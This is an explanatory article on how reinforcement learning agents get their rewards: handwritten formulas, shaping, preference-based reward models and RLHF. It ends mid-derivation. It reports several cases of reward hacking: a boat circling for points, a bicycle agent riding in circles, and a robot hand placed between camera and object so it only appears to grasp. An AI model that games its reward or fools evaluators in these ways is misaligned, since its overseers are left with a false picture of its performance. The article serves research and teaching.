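# Programmed Rewards, Human Feedback and Self-Play: Training Agents When the Goal Is Hard to Specify

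## What a reward is, and why it can be unclear

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error. After the program acts, it receives a number, called the reward, that scores what happened. An algorithm then adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Researchers have used this method to train programs that play Go, steer robots and hold conversations. Someone has to decide where the reward comes from, and for many tasks that is the difficult part.

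A backflip is one of those tasks. In 2017 the AI company OpenAI, together with the safety team at DeepMind, trained a simulated robot called Hopper, a flat figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a single foot, to flip over backwards. The researchers did it in two ways. In one version they wrote a formula that scored the robot's motion from moment to moment, which took them two hours. In the other they wrote no formula. A person looked at pairs of very short video clips and picked the one that came closer to a backflip, about 900 times in all, and a neural network fitted to those choices supplied the score. This took less than an hour of the person's time. Both robots flipped, but OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) calls the one trained on the handwritten formula "a lot less elegant". The formula was this:

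reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint power + 0.05 × backward speed)

The simulator's documentation, Gymnasium's *Hopper*, identifies the quantities. Backward spin is how fast the torso is rotating backwards, height is the height of the top of the robot, and backward speed is its horizontal speed to the rear. Joint power here is the torque on each of the three hinges times the speed at which that hinge is turning, so it is positive when the motors push the way the joints are already moving. Because the bracket multiplies the spin, a robot that jumps high without rotating earns nothing, and one that rotates forwards normally loses points. At the starting height of 1.25 metres, with the other terms at zero, a backward spin of 5 radians per second earns about 6.9 points per step, and the same spin half a metre higher earns about 7.6. The reward therefore depends mainly on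 spin, and the other terms adjust it. The formula has no term for completing a turn or for landing on the foot.

This comparison is informal. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) state in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the research paper behind the demonstration, that they gave the backflip feedback themselves. They also judged its elegance themselves. The hour includes only human time, and the robot also went through about 70 hours of simulated practice. Still, these specialists could not specify a graceful backflip in two hours, though they easily recognised one.

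### Agents, policies and returns

The agent is the software that learns, and the environment is whatever it acts on. For Hopper, the environment is a simulated body, a floor and gravity. At every step the agent receives a description of the current state and selects an action. Hopper's description is eleven numbers (a height, some angles and some speeds), and its action is three numbers, the torques on the hinges. The policy is the rule for choosing an action from the state, and is now usually a neural network. It can be probabilistic, for example giving one action a 70 per cent chance and another 30 per cent. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt.

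In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) uses a thermostat to show how the parts work together. The state is the temperature of the room, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The policy starts by flipping the switch at random. Training then makes the choices that tend to bring more reward, such as heating at 65 degrees, more likely, without anyone supplying the correct action. One large family of algorithms, which OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient* explains, directly raises the probabilities of actions that led to a high total reward and lowers the probabilities of those that led to a low one.

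The total is the return, the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Designers often discount it, so that a reward counts for less the later it arrives. With a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1,

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. A beginners' guide, OpenAI's *Part 1*, gives the everyday reason, that "cash now is better than cash later", and a mathematical one: without a discount, a sum that runs on for ever may not come to a finite value. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, has a small example of how much depends on γ. An agent stands in the middle of a column of three cells. It gets a reward of 1 for stepping off the bottom and nothing for anything else. With γ = 1, going up and going down are worth the same, since an agent that wanders up can come back later and collect. With γ = 0 both are worth nothing,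 because the reward is more than one step away. With γ = 0.9, going down is worth 0.9 and going up about 0.73, and only now does training favour the short way. The designer chooses γ, just as the designer chooses the reward.

The policy learns almost everything about what its designers want from these choices, but some information reaches it in other ways. For example, many robot simulations end an attempt when the robot falls over. Christiano and colleagues found that this rule revealed part of the task even when they hid the reward, so they removed the early endings before testing whether human feedback alone could teach the robots.

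### Where the number comes from

The backflip formula is a programmed reward, which means that code written by people computes the score. The thermostat's reward and the score of a video game are also programmed rewards. For language models, one variant is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which Lambert lists as the newest type of training for them. In RLVR, a program checks each answer, for instance by comparing the result of a sum with the known solution. People supply the problems and the checker for RLVR, while for a formula they choose the quantities to measure and the weight of each.

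In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a network that predicts which behaviour human raters would prefer. The raters' judgements replace a formula written by a programmer, but someone still has to tell the raters what to look for. For the standard robot tasks and games, Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a description of one or two sentences before they began. For a four-legged robot, they asked the contractors to prefer clips in which it was standing upright. The researchers therefore conveyed part of the goal in plain English.

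RLHF for language models needs one more measure. Hopper's training starts from a random policy, whereas a language model already writes fluent text when RLHF begins, and its designers want to keep that ability. They therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model's choices move away from those of the starting version, the reference policy. The usual measure of how far they have moved is the KL divergence. As *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) defines it, for a new set of probabilities P and an old set Q over the possible actions x,

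KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's choices, of the logarithm of the ratio between each choice's new probability and its old one. If nothing has changed, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the divergence is 0. Suppose a model has two possible replies and used to give each half the time. If it now gives the first 99 per cent of the time, the divergence is 0.64 (with natural logarithms). The reverse change, from 99 and 1 per cent to an even split, gives 1.61, because the new policy often gives a reply that the old one almost never gave. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 textbook on the theory of deep learning, similarly describes the KL penalty as one for raising the probability of responses that were unlikely under the reference policy. Because the divergence depends on the direction of the change, it is not a true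 distance, though people in the field often call it one.

In self-play, an agent plays against copies or past versions of itself and the result of the game is its reward, so it needs neither a formula for good behaviour nor human raters. The best-known case is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), AlphaZero started from random play, saw no human games, and received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss at the end of each game. Self-play suits chess because the rules determine who has won and the game is zero-sum (one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss).

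AlphaZero still relied on a good deal of human input, which its paper lists. Its developers gave the program perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to look ahead, to tell when a game was over and to score the result. They designed a grid-shaped encoding of the board, with 17 layers for Go, 119 for chess and 362 for shogi, some of which recorded details such as castling rights and repeated positions. They designed a similar encoding for the moves. They also scaled the random variation in its play to the typical number of legal moves and counted overlong games of chess and shogi as draws. As *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, the encodings differ from game to game, and a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned its own model of the rules for planning ahead, but according to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), it still made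 its actual moves in an environment that applied the real rules. When researchers say a system learned "without human input", they usually mean without human examples or ratings, but people still wrote the rules or the checker.

### Four ways a reward can be unclear

The reward hypothesis, a well-known conjecture, holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number. Murphy remarks that whether this is true depends on what one means by a goal. Even if it is true, it implies only that a suitable number exists. Finding that number can go wrong in several different ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

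Sometimes people can recognise success but cannot write it down. Besides the backflip, Christiano and colleagues mention cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A robot's reward has to be a function of its sensor readings, and it is hard to say which combination of pixels and joint angles amounts to a scrambled egg. Human comparisons are a natural remedy, since people only have to recognise the better attempt, but a language model can now sometimes write the reward instead. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a one-sentence instruction and an outline of the simulated robot in code, and had it write the reward function. Hopper, trained with that function, did a backflip in all 100 test runs. So a goal that is hard to write down in one year may be easy in another. The researchers still had to watch the videos to count the successes. When they asked for a four-legged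 robot to lie down, the instruction did not specify which way up, and a user could tell them it was the wrong way only after seeing the result.

In other cases the goal is clear enough but hard to measure, so the designer has to use a proxy, a measurable stand-in. Murphy gives the example of an agent learning to play football. The goal is to win, but a beginner hardly ever wins, so the designer adds a reward for touching the ball. The agent may then learn to touch the ball, let go and touch it again, indefinitely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the general pattern, in which the designer rewards behaviour that usually accompanies the real objective but has no value in itself. Exploiting the difference between the rewarded behaviour and the objective is known as reward hacking. Football at least has a final score that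 measures the goal. For a household robot, another of the survey's examples, a designer could count dishes put away or minutes taken, but neither would show that the household was better off.

A result can also come late or be hidden from the person judging it. AlphaZero gets its reward only at the end of a game, as a single number that doesn't show which moves earned it. The goal is still clear, and playing enough games gradually separates the good moves from the bad. Hidden results are worse, because practice does not uncover them. In one of OpenAI's experiments, human evaluators used video to judge whether a robot hand was grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers then drew thick white lines into the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. The standard robot tasks had a related problem,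 because their programmed rewards include a penalty for large torques, which a person watching a video cannot see. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty because it could not reflect a viewer's preferences. If gentle use of the motors had been part of the intended goal, comparing video clips would have been a poor way to teach it.

Finally, people may disagree about what is good. Two members of a household can want the same robot to do different things with the papers on the kitchen table, even if both can describe exactly what they want. The early robot and game experiments show little of this. Where human feedback on Atari games did worse than artificial feedback computed from the true score, Christiano and colleagues suggest inconsistency between contractors as one possible cause, along with errors and an uneven pace of work. Such differences are probably mistakes when the game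 has a score, but without one they may reflect real differences in what people value, which collecting more comparisons will not remove. If half the raters prefer one clip and half prefer the other, the best-fitting reward model gives both clips the same score, as it would if every rater had found them equally good.

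## Writing the reward by hand

The most faithful reward is often the simplest one, given only for success. Researchers call such a reward sparse. An agent learns nothing from it until it first succeeds, and at the start of training the agent acts more or less at random. On a straight track, an agent that steps forwards or backwards by coin toss for 100 steps reaches a goal 5 steps away in about 62 per cent of attempts, but a goal 50 steps away only about once in 2.7 million. Many robot tasks resemble the second case. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open a cabinet with a reward for success alone, and the arm's average score was zero to four decimal places. The benchmark's designers had also written a reward that credited steps along the way, which raised the score to 0.12.

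A dense reward is one that the agent receives frequently, and adding extra rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping. Shaping works, but the agent may get more reward from the extra rewards than from reaching the goal.

### When progress pays too well

Suppose an agent starts 5 steps from a goal worth 10 points. The designer adds 1 point for every step closer and subtracts nothing for steps away, and an attempt ends at the goal or after 100 steps. Walking straight to the goal scores 5 + 10 = 15. Alternating one step forward and one step back for the whole attempt scores 50 without reaching the goal. An agent that can keep track of the time can score more by moving back and forth and then reaching the goal on step 99, which takes 52 forward steps and scores 52 + 10 = 62.

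These totals use no discount. With γ = 0.9, the straight walk is worth about 10.7 and the endless shuffle about 5.3, so the agent would head for the goal. With γ = 0.99, the walk is worth about 14.5 and the shuffle about 31.9, so the agent would again choose to shuffle. The discount factor can therefore determine whether the same bonus is harmless or keeps the agent from ever reaching the goal.

Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem while teaching an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal, as they describe in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). Getting closer to the goal earned a reward, but moving further from it cost nothing. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to their account as quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016).

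### Bonuses that cannot be farmed

The obvious repair is to charge as much for a step away as a step closer pays. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses roughly how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to a new state s′, it receives the original reward plus a bonus

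F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an attempt of T steps, with each bonus discounted in the usual way, the bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and the same happens between each later pair of neighbouring brackets, so only the first and last terms remain. If the final state has potential 0, the total is −Φ(s₀). The same holds for a task that never ends, as long as γ is below 1, because γᵀ then shrinks towards zero. The agent has no influence over where it starts, so the bonuses shift the return of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

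In the example, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, and let γ = 1. The potential is −5 at the start and 0 at the goal. Each step closer adds 1 to the reward and each step away subtracts 1. Walking straight to the goal still earns 15, and stepping back and forth earns 0. The agent that dawdles and arrives on step 99 takes 52 steps closer and 47 away, for a net 5, and the 10 for the goal brings its total to 15 as well. The two totals are equal because the original reward didn't favour speed either. A discount factor slightly below 1 would make the direct walk score higher.

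An agent that runs out of time one step short of the goal keeps 4 points in bonuses. This is harmless here because reaching the goal earns more, but in other tasks leftover bonuses could change which policy is best. To guarantee that they don't, the designer has to treat running out of time as an end state with potential 0 too. The last step then adds a bonus equal to the remaining distance, so every attempt collects exactly 5 points in bonuses. Reaching the goal earns 15 points in total and failing earns 5, the same 10-point difference as under the sparse reward.

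Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any bonus of another form can make a bad policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about how the environment behaves. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens this by showing that only bonuses based on a potential are safe even across a much smaller range of environments.

Whether shaping speeds up learning depends on the potential, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will. Klassen points out that the ideal potential of a state is the return that the best policy would get from it, but a designer who knew that would have little left to solve. A rough estimate can still help. In one test, an agent crossed a grid in which each move went the intended way 80 per cent of the time and otherwise in a random direction. The potential was minus the estimated number of moves still needed, calculated as the distance to the goal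 divided by 0.8. Ng and colleagues report that potentials of this sort substantially reduced learning time. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains why the method is safe. For several common algorithms, adding these bonuses has the same effect as starting the agent off with the potentials as its first guess at how good each state is, which it then corrects through experience.

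### The boat that did not finish

Potential-based shaping protects a true reward that the designer already has, so it could not have helped with CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that became the standard example of a badly chosen reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the case. Most people think the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for getting round the course. The researchers trained an agent on the score, assuming it would reflect performance in the race.

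The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just after they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. The mechanism is the same as in the five-step example. But OpenAI's researchers had used a score that somebody else designed for human players, who already knew they were in a race, rather than adding a bonus to a reward for finishing. They would have had to write down a reward for finishing before they could shape it safely. Their proposed remedies included demonstrations by people and a small amount of human feedback, which might have been enough to stop the circling.

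### How specialists write rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked for subtle faults in the reward functions of 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving. They judged that at least 13 used shaping, for example by rewarding a car for keeping to the centre of its lane, overtaking, or not changing lanes. Good drivers usually do these things, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

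Knox and colleagues studied ten of the publications closely. Only one had fully described its reward and the related settings, so they relied mostly on writing to the researchers. Eight of the ten used shaping, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe. For nine of the ten, Knox and colleagues could calculate the total reward for two simple cases, one in which a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher than staying parked.

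They then calculated how much risk each reward function tolerates. If p is the chance of completing a trip safely, driving and staying parked are equally good when

p × (reward for a safe trip) + (1 − p) × (reward for a crash) = reward for staying parked

If a safe trip earned 100, a crash −100 and staying parked 0, then p would be one half, and a car that crashed on just under half its trips would score better than one that stayed parked. By the team's rough estimate, even the strictest of the nine reward functions would favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

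One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety doesn't matter. The calculations also leave out discounting, which nearly all the publications used in training. Lenient penalties have a practical defence too, because a car that drives badly at first may learn never to move if crashes are penalised too heavily. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a light penalty and raise it to its true weight as the driving improves. That seems right to me, but the designer still has to decide what the true weight is, and none of the eight publications that used shaping had separated the true reward from the shaping.

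Knox and colleagues turned tests like these into a list of eight checks for designers. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating a driving reward, and noted that driving is too complex for some of the checks to be practical by hand.

Eight research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They trained an agent, watched it, adjusted the numbers in the reward and trained again. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward this way. They then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, each spend an hour designing a reward by trial and error.

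The task was set on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had 200 steps and was meant to spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and on each step it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose an algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. An obvious correct choice was to give a reward of 1 whenever the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise. Every available algorithm could learn from this, but 97 per cent of participants shaped the reward instead.

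Only 14 of the 30 participants submitted a reward whose best policy solved the task in every layout of food and water. The usual mistake was to rank the four conditions by how good they seemed. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. This fails because rewards accumulate. An agent that stays at the water keeps collecting 0.3 a step, while a trip to the food risks thirst and −1 a step, so the best policy is to drink for ever. Some 83 per cent of participants judged conditions one at a time in this way, and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up.

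Trial and error also produced rewards that were tied to the algorithm used to test them. Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 different rewards for this task and ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger. When they changed only the discount factor or the learning rate (the size of each adjustment in training), the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale where 1 means identical. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. These results come from a single toy task done under time pressure, but choosing four numbers for a toy task should be easier than writing a reward for driving.

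### Do goals work better for non-specialists?

In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested whether people without technical training do better by stating a goal than by assigning points. The 15 participants, recruited online, each watched videos of three tasks, such as a robot moving a suitcase, and tried to specify the behaviour in both ways. To state a goal, they ticked the facts that should be true at the end. To specify a reward, they filled in a table of points for taking a given action while a given fact was true.

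Participants got 18 per cent of the goals right and 47 per cent of the rewards. They often described the process instead of the outcome, such as by ticking "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot puts it down before the end. In a follow-up with five people, the researchers added animations that showed when a fact stopped being true, and participants got 73 per cent of the goals and 67 per cent of the rewards right. In another version, with 15 people and a simpler way of assigning points, both figures were 67 per cent. Participants still rated the workload higher for rewards (12.7 against 9.4 on a 20-point scale) and took about 1.8 times as long over them.

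So ordinary users may find rewards less alien than specialists assume, at least in a world with six or seven facts and no chance events. The 47 per cent is not comparable with the identical figure for Booth's specialists, because a reward in the 2025 study counted as correct if the best behaviour under it matched one video, whereas the specialists' rewards had to work in 12 layouts.

### Tasks that no reward expresses

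Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that, for some tasks, even a designer who makes no mistakes cannot write a suitable Markov reward. Markov rewards are the standard kind, and depend on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier. One such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is simply the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable: always north, always south, always east and always west. If a reward makes all four optimal, then each of the four moves is optimal in every cell, so an agent that turns at every cell earns just as much. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) uses the same reasoning to show that, in rock, paper, scissors, no Markov reward makes playing each with equal probability the only optimal policy.

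The proof assumes a finite environment, a fixed discount factor, and deterministic rewards and policies, and it does not consider whether an agent would learn the task. It also takes the description of the state as given. If the state on the grid included the agent's previous move, a designer could reward the agent for repeating it. The result therefore counts against only a narrow form of the reward hypothesis, in which the reward cannot depend on the relevant history.

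Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists and otherwise reports that none does. It needs a complete model of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies, and the designer of a household robot is unlikely to have both. The model matters because a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

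### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Usually the designer has a proxy and wants to know whether it will do. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give reward hacking a formal definition. Knox and colleagues dislike the term, since it blames the agent for correctly optimising what the designer wrote. Let J₁ be the expected return of a policy under the proxy and J₂ its expected return under the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

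J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

This means that switching from π to π′ improves the score but makes the real result worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot's only options for each room are to clean it or not. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms.

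Even the safe proxy can be hacked once the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic too. The true reward averages 1.5 and the proxy reward averages 0.5. If the robot switches to cleaning only the attic, the proxy reward rises to 1 while the true reward falls to 1. More generally, the main theorem shows that over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning it scores all policies the same.

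The argument is simplest when the agent can pick a policy by lottery at the start and stick to it. Suppose the proxy and the true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders, so that some policy is best by both and another is worst by both. Lotteries between these two cover every level of return in between. Now suppose some other policy is as good as a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of the best policy by the proxy, but only a 40 per cent chance by the true reward. A lottery with a 50 per cent chance then scores lower than this policy on the proxy and higher on the true reward, which contradicts the assumption. The two percentages must therefore be equal for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies alike. Skalse and colleagues use a different proof to extend the result to policies that depend only on the current state.

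The theorem covers finite environments and Markov rewards, and it depends heavily on which policies are allowed. For any finite set of policies that behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. Allowing only nearly optimal policies does not guarantee such a proxy, because that set still contains infinitely many small variations.

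*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive, and Skalse and colleagues themselves say it is arguably too strict. A single pair of wrongly ranked policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny or they would never come up in training. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for imperfect proxies, but it does not show how often hacking will occur or how bad it will be.

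### Rewards written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models for the trial and error of writing rewards. Text2Reward, the system that produced a backflip from one sentence, could use human feedback to correct its rewards. Eureka, also from 2023, automated the whole cycle. As Chang and colleagues describe it, a language model reads a description of the task and writes a batch of reward functions in code. An algorithm trains a policy with each one, and the model uses the results to write the next batch.

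Eureka keeps only the best reward from the latest round, so one unlucky round can lose earlier progress. Its successor *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) organises the attempts as a tree and uses past results to decide which branch to develop. Another successor, R2E (October 2026), keeps the five best rewards found so far and prompts the language model in three roles: proposing unusual rewards, making cautious repairs, and combining good rewards.

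Chang and colleagues compared these methods on six simulated robot tasks, using the language model Qwen3-Max for every method. REvolve, an evolutionary method, normally relies on human feedback, but they used a version adapted to run without it. In the table, a score of 0 matches the result of training with a sparse reward, and a score of 1 matches the result of training with the reward written by the benchmark's designers.

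| Reward | Average over six tasks | Average without the cabinet task |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0 | 0 |
| Written by specialists | 1 | 1 |
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| REvolve | 1.85 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R2E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

Much of the advantage comes from the cabinet task, where the specialists' reward scored only 0.12 and R2E's scored 1.00. R2E also beat the specialists on the other five tasks, but by less. Eureka did worse than the specialists on two of those five, including a robot hand task where it scored 4.9 against their 6.9. So for simulated robots, a language model can now write a better dense reward than the people who built the benchmark.

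The language model solves the problem of sparse feedback, but people still have to choose what counts as success. Chang and colleagues choose between candidate rewards using a measure that people supplied for each task, such as forward speed for a four-legged robot, and the policy never trains on that measure directly. This is a good defence against farmed bonuses, because a reward that taught an agent to step back and forth would do badly on a count of goals reached, and the search would drop it. But in CoastRunners, a search guided by the game's score would have favoured rewards that sent the boat to the lagoon.

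## Learning the reward from human comparisons

A search over candidate rewards needs a measure of success, and for some tasks nobody can write that measure down either. Christiano and colleagues inferred it from people's choices between video clips, as with the backflip. But most of their tests used tasks with a known score, so that they could hide it from the agent and later use it to check what the agent had learned.

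### The training loop

The method trains two neural networks at the same time, a policy and a reward model. The policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the reward that the reward model predicts. Meanwhile, the system shows a person pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell", and the system discards the "can't tell" pairs. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average. The system refits the reward model as the answers come in, and the policy trains on the updated rewards, which produces new behaviour for people to compare.

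People judged less than 1 per cent of the agent's experience, so the system had to select which pairs of clips to show them. It trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the human judgements, and averaged their outputs to get the reward. It then drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and kept those on which the three models' predictions of the person's choice differed most. The aim was to collect judgements on behaviour for which the models' predictions were still unreliable. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

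The reward model learned much less from each comparison of single frames than from each comparison of clips, but longer clips took people longer to watch. The researchers compromised on roughly the shortest clips that people could follow without first having to work out the situation.

### From choices to rewards

The reward model gives a number to every moment of a clip, and these numbers add up to a total. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 is

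P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For totals of 2 and 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 per cent. Totals of 12 and 11 also give 73 per cent, because only the difference counts. A difference of 3 gives 95 per cent, and a difference of 10 gives 99.995 per cent. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

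No real rater is as reliable as that last figure implies, because people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10 per cent of the time. In the example, the prediction becomes 0.9 × 73 + 0.1 × 50, or about 71 per cent, and no prediction can exceed 95 per cent.

To fit the reward model, an algorithm adjusts the network to make the following loss as small as possible:

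loss = −Σ [ μ₁ log P(clip 1 preferred) + μ₂ log P(clip 2 preferred) ]

The sum runs over all the pairs that people have judged. For each pair, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the person chose clip 1, the reverse if the person chose clip 2, and both are one half for a tie. If the clips' totals are 2 and 1 and there is no allowance for random answers, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the clip with the higher total and 1.31 otherwise. The allowance matters most when a person mistakenly chooses a clip with a much lower total. If the totals differ by 10, the loss for that choice is 10 without the allowance and about 3 with it, so a single mistake has less influence on the fitted reward.

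The researchers found that people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them, although scores would seem to give more information. Even without human inconsistency, a reward model for the robot tasks learned much better from comparisons than from the exact total reward of each clip, probably because the totals varied so widely. On Atari games, where the researchers had limited the size of the rewards, neither was consistently better.

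### Robots and Atari games

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues also ran the method with synthetic answers computed from the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. On the four-legged robot, however, human answers beat synthetic ones, apparently because the instruction to prefer an upright robot provided useful shaping. With 1,400 synthetic answers, the agents did slightly better than agents that received the true reward. The researchers suggest that the fitted reward was better shaped because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. Each result with human answers comes from a single training run, and one of the researchers gave the answers for two of the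 eight tasks.

Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, each with 5,500 human comparisons. Agents trained on human comparisons usually did as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on the same number of synthetic ones. On Breakout and Space Invaders, even agents trained on synthetic comparisons never matched those trained on the true score.

In Enduro, a racing game in which the player has to overtake other cars, the agent trained with human feedback beat the same kind of algorithm trained on the game's own score. An agent that drives at random hardly ever passes another car, so it can learn little from the score, whereas the raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking. DQN, a different algorithm, did about as well from the score alone, so the human feedback had made up for a weakness of one algorithm rather than identified a goal that the score missed.

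In Qbert, where the player changes the colour of blocks and avoids enemies, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level. With synthetic answers, the agent eventually did almost as well as it did with the true score, so comparisons could in principle convey the goal. The researchers attributed the failure to people finding short clips of Qbert confusing.

The timing of the comparisons also mattered. In one test, the researchers collected them all at the start of training and didn't update the reward model afterwards. On Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The answers in this test were synthetic, so human error didn't cause the problem. The reward model had learned from early play and captured only part of the true reward, and the agent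 later behaved in ways that the early clips didn't cover.

The method was also cheap. The researchers estimated that an Atari agent needed about $25 of computing and $36 of human labour at the US minimum wage. They also trained agents on tasks without a score, using 800 comparisons to teach a two-legged robot to run on one leg and about 1,300 to teach an Enduro driver to keep level with other cars.

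### From clips to replies

For a language model, people compare two complete replies to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure. Developers first train the model on examples of good replies. They then use it to write pairs of replies, collect people's choices and fit a reward model r(x, y), which scores a reply y to a prompt x. The reward model often starts as a copy of the language model, with an added layer that outputs a single number. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy π to maximise

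E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

Here E means the average over prompts and the policy's replies, π_ref is the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from it. In practice, the algorithm subtracts β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) from the reward for each reply. If β is 0.1, a reply that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the starting model loses 0.23 points.

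The penalty addresses the problem that caused the endless rallies in Pong, which is that a reward model is reliable only for the sort of behaviour that people have compared. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons as the agent changed. Developers of language models have typically worked from a fixed batch, so they use the penalty to keep the policy's replies close to those in the batch. The penalty also stops the policy from giving the same high-scoring reply every time.

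The best policy for this objective has an exact formula:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

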